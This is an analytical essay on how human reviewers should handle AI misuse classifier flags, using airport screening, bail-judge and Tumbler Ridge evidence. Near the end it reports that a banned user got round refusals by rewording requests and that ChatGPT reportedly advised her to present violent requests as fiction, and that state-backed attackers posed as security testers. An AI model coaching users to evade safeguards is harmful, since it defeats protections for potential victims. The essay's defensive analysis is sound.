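Airports would like passengers to leave laptops in their bags, because unpacking them slows the queue. European rules allow this where the explosives detection software is good enough, but a laptop in a full bag is harder to inspect than one in a tray. In 2022 Huegli and colleagues tested how much the software helps in both situations.

The analysis covered 98 professional screeners from an international airport. Each judged 384 X-ray images, with up to 15 seconds per image. Sixteen images contained a bomb, 16 a gun and 16 a knife, all built into laptops or other electrical devices such as speakerphones and kettles. One group saw the devices in trays and had no software. The other two groups had simulated software, and saw the devices either in trays or inside bags. The software flagged 12 of the 16 bombs with a frame (a hit rate of 75%) and also flagged 34 harmless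 images (a false alarm rate of 9%). The screeners knew both rates and had practised on 56 images with feedback.

| With software | Devices in trays | Devices in bags |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms ignored | 42% | 54% |
| False alarms cleared | 87% | 92% |
| Unflagged bombs missed | 60% | 82% |
| Bombs found by screener and software together | about 54% | about 39% |

The last row follows from the others and the software's hit rate. When the bombs were in trays, screeners with the software found more of them than screeners without it. But the software had framed 75% of the bombs, so screeners using it would have caught at least that many if they had stopped every bag with a frame.

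The experiment also helps to explain why screeners ignore true alarms. The group with devices in bags ignored more true alarms than the other group, although the software gave both groups the same number of true and false alarms. False alarms alone therefore can't explain the difference. The group with devices in bags had images that were harder to judge, and Huegli and colleagues argue that people who can't tell whether an alarm is true rely on their experience that most alarms are false. Distrust in the ordinary sense seems to matter less, because screeners' answers to a questionnaire about trust didn't correlate significantly with how often they followed the software.

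Huegli and colleagues attribute the missed unflagged bombs to over-reliance on the software. This is probably only part of the reason, because the group without software must have missed at least 46% of the bombs in trays. Nobody tested devices in bags without software, so the experiment can't show how many of those bombs a screener working alone would have found. Each screener also saw only four unflagged bombs. Screeners did much better on unflagged bombs in the later experiment with misplaced frames, probably because those bombs were easier to recognise.

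Huegli and colleagues recommend letting passengers leave electronics in their bags, provided every bag that triggers an alarm goes to secondary search. They also want screeners to keep inspecting every image.

### What a clearance is worth

A clearance should make a threat less likely. How much less depends on how often people clear true alarms compared with false ones:

odds after clearing = odds before × (share of true alarms cleared / share of false alarms cleared).

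With electronics in the bag, screeners cleared 54% of true alarms and 92% of false ones, so a clearance multiplied the odds of a bomb by 0.54/0.92, or about 0.59. The software had raised 12 true alarms and 34 false ones, which means 26% of the framed bags held a bomb. On average, a screener cleared 6.5 of the true alarms and 31.3 of the false ones. About 17% of the cleared bags therefore still held a bomb.

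The screeners' judgement was much more informative when they upheld an alarm than when they cleared one. They upheld 46% of true alarms and only 8% of false ones, so the odds that a bag held a bomb rose almost sixfold when they upheld the alarm. About two thirds of the bags they stopped after an alarm held a bomb. They could often recognise a bomb, but failing to recognise one was only weak evidence that the bag was safe.

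An alarm from this software multiplies the odds of a bomb by about 8.3. If a screener then examines the bag and clears it, the odds are still 4.9 times those for a bag that nobody has examined. A reviewer who rereads a flagged conversation and finds nothing wrong may feel that the matter is settled, even though the account is still much more suspicious than average.

People do much better with familiar objects. *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers 33,819 bags that more than 100 screeners had checked at a major airport. The researchers ran detection software on the same images and had an expert review the decisions. The software flagged 13,240 bags, of which 8,288 contained something forbidden. The screeners had passed 840 of those 8,288 bags and 4,473 of the 4,952 flagged wrongly.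 A screener's decision to pass a flagged bag therefore multiplied the odds that it held contraband by about 0.11, which makes the decision far more informative than in the bomb experiment.

Most of the bags the screeners stopped contained power banks, which are common and easy to recognise. The screeners seem to have decided without seeing the software's flags, so these figures measure how well people judge such bags, but not how repeated false alarms would affect their judgment. Even so, 16% of the flagged bags they passed contained contraband, almost the same share as in the bomb experiment, because contraband was so common to begin with.

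Huang and colleagues also compared two ways of combining people with software. In the first, people review only the bags that the software flags. They count the 840 bags as caught in their table for this arrangement, although the screeners had let them through. By the paper's earlier counts, this arrangement would catch 7,448 of the 8,627 bags with contraband, or 86%. In the second, every flagged bag is stopped and people check the rest. This would catch all 8,627, but only if people and software never missed the same item, which is doubtful. It would also stop 14,324 bags, compared with 7,927 in the first.

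### When to clear without searching

Whether a remaining risk of 16% or 17% is acceptable depends on the cost of a miss. Let *r* be the probability that a threat remains after the second look, *M* the cost of letting a real threat through, *S* the cost of a further search, and *s* the share of threats that the search would find. Clearing the item costs *rM* on average. Searching costs *S*, plus (1 − *s*)*rM* for the threats that the search misses. Clearing is therefore cheaper only when

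*r* × *s* × *M* < *S*.

If the search finds nearly everything, a screener should clear an item when the remaining probability of a threat times the harm of a miss is less than the burden of a search. At a remaining probability of 17%, that means clearing the bag only if missing the threat is less than about six times as bad as doing a search. That may be true of a power bank, but clearly not of a bomb.

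Real bombs are much rarer than in the experiment. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one bag in 100 million contained one. A bag that set off an alarm and was then cleared would have about a 1 in 20 million chance of containing a bomb. A search that cost $5 in staff time and delay would still be worthwhile if a missed bomb cost more than about $100 million, as the loss of a full airliner surely would. If bombs were 100 times rarer still, the break-even cost would be $10 billion, and it would be much less clear whether the search was worthwhile. But bombs are rare partly because attackers expect a search, so they might become more common if an airport stopped searching.

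The same rule leads to different decisions for different kinds of AI misuse. Suppose a classifier flags requests for fake product reviews, and 20% of its flags are real. If reviewers recognise these as well as screeners recognise power banks, about 2.7% of the requests they clear will be real misuse. A further ten-minute check would then be worthwhile only if one missed request did more damage than about six hours of staff time could repair. Reviewers should therefore clear these flags by reading the request, without a further check.

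Suppose 1 in 640 flags on the question about viral shells is real, as in the earlier estimate for Iris. If reviewers are no better with virology than screeners were with bombs in bags, a cleared flag still has about a 1 in 1,080 chance of being real. A specialist's check that costs $100 would then pay for itself if the average missed attacker does more than about $110,000 of harm. Most people who get one dangerous answer will never manage to build a weapon, but if 1 missed attacker in 10,000 caused a $100 billion disaster, the average miss would cost $10 million, about 90 times that threshold.

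A reviewer would have to be extremely good at recognising attackers to justify clearing that flag without a check. On these assumptions, the remaining probability that the user is an attacker would have to be below 1 in 100,000. To meet that threshold, a reviewer who cleared nearly all the innocent users could clear no more than about 1 attacker in 160. The airport screeners let through about 1 in 10 of the forbidden items that the software flagged, and most of those were power banks.

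All these costs are guesses, and a company would have to choose its own. Writing them down would still be useful, because reviewers already guess at the costs when they clear a flag, and two reviewers may guess very differently.

### The case for clearing on screen

Searching every bag that sets off an alarm means opening more harmless bags. In the experiment with devices in bags, on-screen resolution would have sent about 12 of 336 harmless bags to secondary search, counting those that screeners stopped without an alarm. An automated decision would have sent about 43. The number of bombs caught would have risen from about 6 of 16 to nearly 13, if the search found every bomb. That is an excellent trade-off when 4% of the images contain bombs. If explosives were in 1 bag in 10,000, the airport would have to open about 2,000 more harmless bags for each additional bomb it caught.

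The people who open the bags are also subject to the prevalence effect. When screeners cleared some alarms first, about two thirds of the flagged bags that went to search held a bomb. Without that step, the share would have been about a quarter, and at a real checkpoint it would be far lower. Staff who open thousands of harmless bags may begin to search carelessly, which would lower *s* in the rule. An airport that switches to automated decisions should therefore test its secondary searches as well as its screeners.

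On-screen clearance is also reasonable where people are good at the task. Screeners in the 2022 experiment were very good at finding guns, even inside electronics, because guns are dense and have a familiar shape. Hügli and colleagues compared detection systems of different reliability and found that the software matters most where people do badly alone. An authority could therefore let screeners clear alarms on objects they recognise but require a search for unidentified blocks of organic material. Similarly, people who review AI misuse flags could be allowed to clear a fraud flag after reading the flagged text, but not a virology flag.

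Better scanners strengthen the case for automated decisions at least as much as the case for keeping people in the decision. Computed tomography may raise fewer false alarms, so screeners would have more reason to believe an alarm, and they would have a three-dimensional image to judge it by. But with fewer false alarms, it would also take less work to search every bag that sets off an alarm. Automated decisions already gave the best detection in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*.

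The 2022 study also took place at only one airport with one country's training, and missing a simulated bomb had no consequences. These limits don't make it likely that a second look beats a search, but they do mean that a company shouldn't assume its own reviewers clear 54% of true flags. It could measure the real figure with seeded conversations.

### What could count as a search

A second look by a machine can be effective if its mistakes are independent of the first look's mistakes. The National Research Council considered sending luggage through the same scanner several times, assuming that each scan detected 90% of threats and raised a false alarm on 20% of harmless bags.

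| Rule | Threats detected | Harmless bags flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One scan | 90% | 20% |
| Alarm on both of two scans | 81% | 4% |
| Alarm on at least two of three | 97.2% | 10.4% |
| Alarm on at least three of five | 99.1% | 5.8% |

With five scans, detection improves and false alarms fall by more than two thirds. The council reasoned that the bag would shift on the belt between scans, making each scan an independent test. This is optimistic, because a food as dense as an explosive will still be that dense after the bag shifts, and the scanner may raise the same false alarm five times. Running one classifier five times on the same conversation would be even less useful, because the text would be identical each time.

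The council also suggested other kinds of evidence. Mass spectrometry identifies a chemical from traces on the bag, and X-ray diffraction measures how the atoms in a material are arranged. Both can distinguish substances that look alike in an ordinary scan. Airports could also use information from other checkpoints or about a passenger's travel habits. For a chatbot request, the nearest equivalent is evidence from outside the flagged conversation.

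*Account history* is the easiest to get. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes stolen company credentials, where each request looks ordinary and only the pattern over time is suspicious. A reviewer can learn from the history that an account has moved in two days from writing invoices to redesigning viruses, which rereading a single request could not show. History can also count in a user's favour. Anthropic says it is factoring "a range of account trust signals" into the safeguards of Claude Opus 5 and 5.5. But an attacker can build up a harmless history, and a new user has none, so a record with nothing suspicious in it is weak evidence either way.

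*The user's institution* may know whether the work is real. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a scheme Anthropic developed with more than 100 business customers, an automated system sends flagged issues to the customer, and Anthropic's employees do not review them. According to TechRadar, regulated firms asked for this because their own staff are cleared to read confidential material. A hospital can ask its employee about a strange request, or discover that the employee never sent it. But it can also believe its own staff too readily, and it can't see whether the same attack is hitting other customers.

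Confirmation from an institution is even less useful when the institution itself is the threat. Anthropic cites an American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Scientists in such a programme would have a real employer, a laboratory and a manager willing to confirm the project. Checking with an institution works better for exposing a lone impostor.

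*Asking the user a question* takes almost no effort, and it is useful if the answer contains something a reviewer can check, such as the name of a biosafety officer or an approved protocol number. A plausible story is much weaker evidence, because Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, and a skilled attacker may well explain the work more fluently than a nervous student.

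*Review by a specialist or a stronger model* falls between a second look and a search. A virologist has no new facts about the user, but can see that a requested change makes no sense for gene therapy when the classifier and an ordinary reviewer would both miss it. Anthropic's Safeguards team includes experts in enforcement and threat intelligence, so the company can do some specialist review itself. A stronger model may help for the same reason, and it can read far more conversations than a specialist can. But the second language model in the GitHub study missed nearly all of the first one's errors, so a company would have to check that the stronger model doesn't make the same mistakes as the classifier.

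Whether a check counts as a search depends on how much its results differ between attackers and innocent users. Suppose that 95% of innocent users and 30% of attackers have an unremarkable history, and that an institution confirms the work of 80% of innocent users and 2% of attackers. These figures are invented to show the scale of the difference. If 1 flag in 640 is real, a flag that a reviewer clears after reading it still has about a 1 in 1,080 chance of being real. If a second reader with independent errors also clears it, the chance falls to about 1 in 1,850. If the reviewer relies on an unremarkable history and the institution's confirmation instead of a reading, the chance is about 1 in 81,000.

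A failed check is much less conclusive. On the same assumptions, an institution would fail to confirm 20% of innocent users, many of them students or people who work alone. A failed check raises the risk from 1 in 640 to about 1 in 130, which is a reason to look further or keep the restriction, but hardly a reason to suspend an account, let alone call the police.

The cheapest checks should come first. If a specialist spent an hour on each of 500 flags a day, the company would need more than 60 specialists at work every day. Instead, software can check the account history for all 500 and clear some, a question to the user can settle some of the rest, and specialists can review the few dozen that remain. Every stage that clears flags also clears some attackers, so the company should measure how many attackers get through the whole process.

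### Fallback and the need to override

The most effective way to reduce the pressure on reviewers may be to make a wrong flag less disruptive, by using a fallback instead of an outright refusal. A refusal stops the biologist's work until someone overrides the classifier, so the reviewer feels obliged to decide quickly. With a fallback, the reviewer can wait to check the flag properly or leave it in place unchecked.

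At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic called an answer from the weaker model "a far better experience than an outright refusal", and it later explained that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model. This was an obvious false alarm, but the user lost almost nothing, because any recent model can explain what protein is.

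The current rules depend on the subject. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, some requests about building advanced AI models now fall back to Opus 5, as flagged biology requests do, while attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning get no fallback. Users see a notice and a label on the answer, and can report a mistaken block. They can also edit the message and try again on Fable, which helps both honest users who phrased a question badly and attackers looking for a phrasing that works.

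The notice still matters because people can't contest a flag they don't know about. Anthropic originally hid Fable 5's safeguards against some work on building advanced AI models. After complaints, it told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguards visible, though it warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Hiding restrictions gives attackers less to learn from, but it also makes it harder for users to tell the company which flags are wrong.

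Fallback also has drawbacks. In the Claude apps, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, and the original message may then trigger the classifier again. In some categories, including biology, users pay for requests that the classifiers block before any answer, which Anthropic says is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because some of their prompts were refused or went to Opus 4.8. The weaker model's answer may also not be good enough for a professional virologist, so the pressure for an override remains in the areas where misuse would be worst.

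Fallback also works only when the danger comes from the stronger model's abilities. It can keep an expert-level answer from someone designing a virus, as long as the weaker model is too weak to help. It does nothing about a user who describes a plan to attack a former colleague, because that user doesn't need a capable model. Someone still has to decide whether the threat is real and whom to tell.

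A better classifier reduces the need for both fallbacks and overrides. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the newest cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives. Part of that reduction came from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 help people find software vulnerabilities, but not write code to exploit them. Reviewers would no longer need to clear requests for that kind of help one by one.

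### The cancelled alert in Baltimore County

A reviewer can make the right decision and still fail to prevent harm if the people who act on the alarm never hear of that decision. This happened at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, on 20 October 2025. Omnilert, software that searches the school system's camera images for guns, flagged a 16-year-old student who had been eating crisps with friends after football practice. Police officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him, searched him and found the empty crisp packet, The Baltimore Banner reported.

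The timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025) shows that someone did check the machine's mistaken alarm, although people often say nobody did.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police facilitator review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
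| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The reviewers correctly cleared the alert in about two minutes. Eleven minutes later, the principal set off a police response to it. The school system says that principals receive these alerts only "for awareness purposes", but the principal had good reason to be frightened by the picture and was able to phone for help.

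Maryland's inspector general for education investigated why the cancellation did not stop the principal. The Baltimore Banner reports that the principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the separate text announcing the cancellation. The principal tried to reach safety staff and noticed the cancellation only after police said they had cleared the school grounds.

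Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department, so some people in the department could have known that it was cancelled while officers were still driving to the school. By then, the software's uncertain judgement had turned into what sounded like a witness report of a person with a weapon, and the officers were responding to that. According to WMAR, several of them looked at the picture at the scene and concluded that the object looked more like a bag.

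The school superintendent said the program had done what it was supposed to do. That fairly describes the software and the first review, since fewer than 1% of the system's thousands of alerts had required a call to the police and the reviewers were there to cancel the rest. It does not cover the second route to the police, which bypassed the reviewers. The inspector general recommended that the school system reconsider how many people receive alerts, use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, and train staff and police twice a year. The same report warned that the school system loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

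Sending alerts to fewer people and providing more training would help, but attaching the reviewers' decision to the alert would be more reliable. Anyone who opened the picture would then see the word "cancelled" across it, and staff would have to check the alert's current status before calling the police. A principal who still thought the reviewers were wrong could tell them directly, and could tell the police that trained reviewers had looked at the image and disagreed.

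A flag at an AI company can spread in the same way. One classifier alert might lower an account's trust score, enter a suspension queue and reach a team that deals with the police. If a reviewer clears it in only one of those places, the biologist may still lose the account a week later. The company should keep a single record of each flag, which every team must check before acting. The record should say whether the reviewer only reread the conversation or found new evidence. If reviewers cleared several flags on one account only by rereading the conversations, the company may need to search for new evidence. If the user's laboratory has confirmed the project, the same questions about viral shells shouldn't keep counting against the account.

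## When context justifies overriding a classifier

A reviewer makes a *contextual override* when they set aside a classifier's verdict in one case because of information the classifier did not have. For example, a reviewer can clear a flag on a conversation about viral shells after confirmation from a laboratory. This differs from rereading the conversation and disagreeing about what it means. A reviewer also has reason to go further than the classifier did if they learn, for instance, that the user lost a laboratory job for stealing samples.

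### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of when to override a formula in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken a leg. Any sensible person would now disregard the formula, because it uses factors such as age and academic field but doesn't account for broken legs.

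Meehl was mostly arguing for formulas, though. In 1989 he, Robyn Dawes and David Faust wrote in *Science* that people who are free to overrule a formula tend to find too many exceptions. The broken leg is an unusually good exception because the doctor is very unlikely to be wrong about it, everyone knows how it affects a trip to the cinema, and the professor was not trying to fool the formula.

Applied to the review of AI misuse, the argument needs four premises:

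1. The reviewer knows something that the classifier did not.
2. That information changes the probability that the user is dangerous.
3. The reviewer gives it roughly the right weight.
4. A wrongdoer could not easily produce the same information.

Reviewers can often establish the first premise just by opening the account's history. The other three are harder to establish, and most of the evidence on human discretion concerns how much weight people give to what they know.

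### Judges and hiring managers

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm used factors such as age, past convictions and pending charges to predict whether a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before the case ended, and then recommended release or detention. The judges also saw information that the algorithm did not use, such as a full description of the charges and, in some cases, notes about mental illness. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

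Comparing the judges with the algorithm is hard because nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released. The researchers addressed this by using the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases more or less at random within each shift. Strict and lenient judges therefore saw similar defendants, so the lenient judges' results helped to show how the defendants detained by strict judges would have behaved. The researchers then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because otherwise a strict judge would have looked skilled simply for releasing fewer people.

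When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have done, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges could have done better by flipping a coin. On average, the overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have differed in how they used the extra information. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, and more of them had worked in law enforcement. This description is tentative because the better judges were only 10% of 62, or about six people.

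Angelova and colleagues also cite a 2018 study in which Hoffman, Kahn and Li found that hiring managers with high override rates made worse hires. If the managers' private impressions had been valuable, those who acted on them most should have made better hires.

Experiments on people working with AI give a similar result. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to make a decision. But when people alone outperformed the AI, the combination tended to do better than either. An AI company should therefore find out which kinds of flag its reviewers judge better than the classifier, and give them more freedom to override it on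 those.

The company cannot do this by copying the bail study because it would have too few real cases. The average judge in that study decided about 610 cases, and dozens of releases ended in misconduct. If 1 in 640 flags were real, a reviewer who handled 610 would probably meet one attacker or none. The company could still assign flags to reviewers at random to find out who clears far more than their colleagues do, but this would not show who is right. To find that out, it would have to plant test conversations with fabricated context, such as a forged letter from an employer or a suspicious account history.

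### Call screeners and a faulty score

People did much better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used public records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. If the tool predicted a high enough risk that a child would be taken into care, it labelled the report a "mandatory" investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

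Some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so staff sometimes saw a score based on an incomplete history. The county disclosed the problem, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with recalculated ones, using data on 11,802 reports.

Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score, but about 30% of the others. The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, since more than half led the agency to open a case for the family, compared with 15% for the other reports in that range.

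Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the reports that the tool had wrongly labelled mandatory, compared with 66% of all reports with that label. So they noticed some of the mistakes but left most uncorrected, perhaps because overriding the label required a supervisor's approval.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the staff did well, though the study could not test them. Staff could see the original call and the records behind the score. They had learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to interpret those records. The tool also showed no explanation that might have discouraged them from looking for themselves. Their task was probably also easier than the judges', because they were making up for missing records, while the judges were trying to predict better than a formula that worked as intended.

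An AI reviewer is in a similar position when the classifier lacked an important fact about where a message came from. For example, the message may come from a hospital's poison-control service, or the suspicious text may come from a document the user only asked the model to summarise. Reviewers can correct such mistakes reliably if they can open the original material. They are more like the judges when the classifier had all the relevant information and they just have a different feeling about the user.

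A company could tell these situations apart by asking reviewers to name the fact the classifier lacked and explain how it changes the risk. "The document came from a customer's inbox" would be acceptable, but "the user seems genuine" would not. Reviewers who uphold a flag should write a similar note, so that both decisions still take about the same effort.

Reviewers may also agree with the classifier to protect themselves. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. A recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright found the results consistent with recommendations changing the consequences of certain decisions for the judge. A reviewer who clears a flag may similarly worry about being blamed for ignoring it. Managers can reduce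 that worry by judging an override on the evidence available at the time, which a written note would record.

### Watching passengers for signs of fear

Some context is real but is only weak evidence of risk. For years, officers of the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) watched passengers in airport queues for signs of stress, fear or deception, under a programme called Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques. They gave points for each sign and sent passengers with enough points for extra screening. An officer can notice trembling hands, which an X-ray machine cannot, but many nervous passengers are just afraid of flying.

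In 2013, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed meta-analyses covering more than 400 studies and concluded that people detect deception from behaviour about as well as chance, or slightly better. The TSA had spent about $900 million on its behaviour detection programme since 2007. Referral rates at the 49 airports examined ranged from 0 to 26 per 160 hours of work, which suggests officers applied very different standards.

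The programme's best evidence was a 2011 government study, which reported that behaviour detection was about nine times as likely as random selection to identify a high-risk traveller. But the auditors pointed out that officers knew which passengers had been picked at random, so they could have examined the others more thoroughly. In 2017 the auditors reviewed the TSA's revised list of 36 behavioural signs and found no valid evidence for 28 of them.

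Arrests made the programme look more useful than it was. According to the auditors' 2010 report, about 152,000 referrals between 2004 and 2008 led to 1,083 arrests, mostly for matters like immigration offences, outstanding warrants and false documents. These arrests give little evidence of whether the officers could have spotted a bomber. The auditors also found that at least 16 people later linked to terrorist plots had passed through airports where the programme operated. This is weak evidence against the programme, because nobody knows whether those people showed signs of stress or had anything to hide on the day.

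Reviewers may notice that a user is polite, writes like a tired student, or sounds oddly cold. A company can test whether such a cue is useful by comparing how often it appears in confirmed misuse and in flagged cases that proved harmless. If it is about equally common in both, reviewers should ignore it, however strong an impression it makes. The company should not count unrelated violations, such as a shared password, as successes of its weapons review.

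### Claimed and verified context

*Claimed context* is what users say about themselves or their purpose, so attackers can make it up. *Verified context* comes from a source the user does not control, such as a university biosafety office that confirms a project.

In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were running defensive tests. They used it against about 30 organisations and breached a few. Real security testers tell Claude much the same thing, so the claim alone could not distinguish the attackers from honest users.

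Like any other check, a piece of context deserves more weight the more its frequency differs between attackers and innocent users. The next table compares users' claims with confirmation from an institution, for a flag that has a 1 in 640 chance of being real. The percentages are invented.

| Context | Innocent users | Attackers | Chance that the flag is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| User claims a legitimate purpose, and attackers do so equally often | 60% | 60% | 1 in 640 |
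| User claims a legitimate purpose, and attackers do so more often | 60% | 90% | 1 in 427 |
| Institution confirms the project | 80% | 2% | 1 in 25,600 |

In the second row, a good explanation makes the user slightly more likely to be an attacker, because attackers prepare their explanations and honest users often don't think they need one. A company should measure the real percentages before treating explanations as suspicious. But a reviewer who automatically clears users with a plausible explanation is assuming that attackers rarely have one, which the espionage case contradicts. An explanation is most useful for showing the reviewer what to check.

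Verification can fail too. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean operatives had used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at American technology companies under false identities. Those employers could have truthfully confirmed that the operatives worked for them. A reviewer should therefore find the institution's contact details independently and ask about the project and the request as well as the person's job. Confirmation of one project doesn't cover the user's later requests unless the company has granted standing permission.

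Reviewers usually have nobody to ask whether a threat of violence is real. A publisher can confirm that someone is writing a crime novel, but most people who write violent stories have no publisher, and no institution can confirm that a person will not hurt anyone. Reviewers must rely on the conversation, the account's history and their own judgement.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. The attack wounded another 27 people, according to the B.C. government (2026).

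OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. In a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether it had broken the rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI did not contact the police because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold. After the police released the shooter's name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account. Sam Altman, its chief executive, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

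The classifier raised a correct flag, and people upheld it. The only dispute is whether the flag justified calling the police.

Less is certain about how OpenAI made that decision. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees discussed the case and some urged senior managers to contact the police. In a lawsuit filed in California in September 2026, British Columbia alleges that the review team recommended a referral and the company's leaders refused. Weichel (2026) notes in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that these allegations haven't been proved in court. They also aren't fully independent of the Journal's reporting, because the lawsuit relies on it as well as on whistleblowers, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before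 Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

Thirty people who were at the school allege more specifically that OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the safety staff. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, quotes a denial from Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer. Kwon called it "absolutely false" that the head of global affairs had taken part in the decision, and said public relations played no role. The investigators and the legal department report to Kwon. His quoted denial addresses who made the decision and why, but not whether some staff recommended calling the police.

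Suppose senior managers did overrule the reviewers. That could still have been reasonable if the managers knew something relevant that the reviewers did not, such as how many similar accounts the company had seen and how few had led to violence. Concern about bad publicity would not justify the decision, because it has no bearing on whether the user was dangerous. The bail study gives some reason to doubt senior people who overrule a recommendation without better information about the case. Only OpenAI's internal records or testimony from the people involved can show what happened.

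The second account is a clear example of claimed context. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) describes an investigation by Mark Follman of *Mother Jones* magazine, who reviewed large parts of the shooter's chat history. Follman reported that the shooter told ChatGPT about the ban, and that the chatbot advised her to give false context by presenting violent requests as fictional or hypothetical. It sometimes refused, but she reportedly got round refusals by repeating or rewording her requests.

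The public may soon be able to check much of this. On 3 December 2026, a federal judge ordered that the chat logs be released on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The logs may not show whether OpenAI's systems ever flagged the second account, which OpenAI declined to tell Follman. OpenAI has said it did not know about the account until after the shooting.

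The ban also removed useful context. The new account began with a clean record, so a reviewer might have seen only someone asking for violent fiction. If the reviewer had also seen the June history, the same requests would have looked like an attempt to get around a ban. Linking a new account to an old one can therefore help a reviewer more than reading either one more closely. OpenAI already had a system for finding banned users who returned, but it missed this one, and O'Leary promised to improve it.

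### When to tell the police

An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company's threshold for a referral in 2025 was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". A strict reading excludes a person who is clearly dangerous but has not mentioned a date. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be about to commit violence without discussing the target, the means and the timing with ChatGPT. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

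OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the current process. Trained reviewers look at a flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, act on a violation or send the case for closer review. Investigators then assess the most serious cases against structured criteria. The company still tells the police only about an "imminent and credible risk", so the change is mainly in what reviewers may accept as evidence of that risk.

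Some of the work on the criteria seems to have begun before the shooting, since O'Leary wrote on 26 February that OpenAI had started consulting experts "several months ago". Whenever a company loosens such a rule, it should review the accounts it recently banned under the old one, because otherwise the new rule protects people only from users the classifier has not yet flagged.

The main argument against a low threshold is that it would expose many harmless people to the police. Suppose 50 users of a chatbot plan serious violence in a given year, and reviewers find 50,000 accounts worrying, including those 50. The next table compares three possible rules, again with invented figures.

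| Rule for telling the police | Accounts referred | Real plans among them | Harmless users reported per real plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| User has stated a target, means and timing | 500 | 15 | 32 |
| More flexible criteria | 5,000 | 35 | 142 |
| Every worrying account | 50,000 | 50 | 999 |

The average number of referrals per plan found understates how many referrals the broadest rule needs to find each additional plan. Moving from the strict rule to the flexible one adds 4,500 referrals and finds 20 more plans, or one for every 225 referrals. Moving from the flexible rule to the broadest one adds 45,000 referrals and finds 15 more, or one for every 3,000. If the police could prevent only half of the attacks they heard about, each extra attack prevented would take twice as many referrals.

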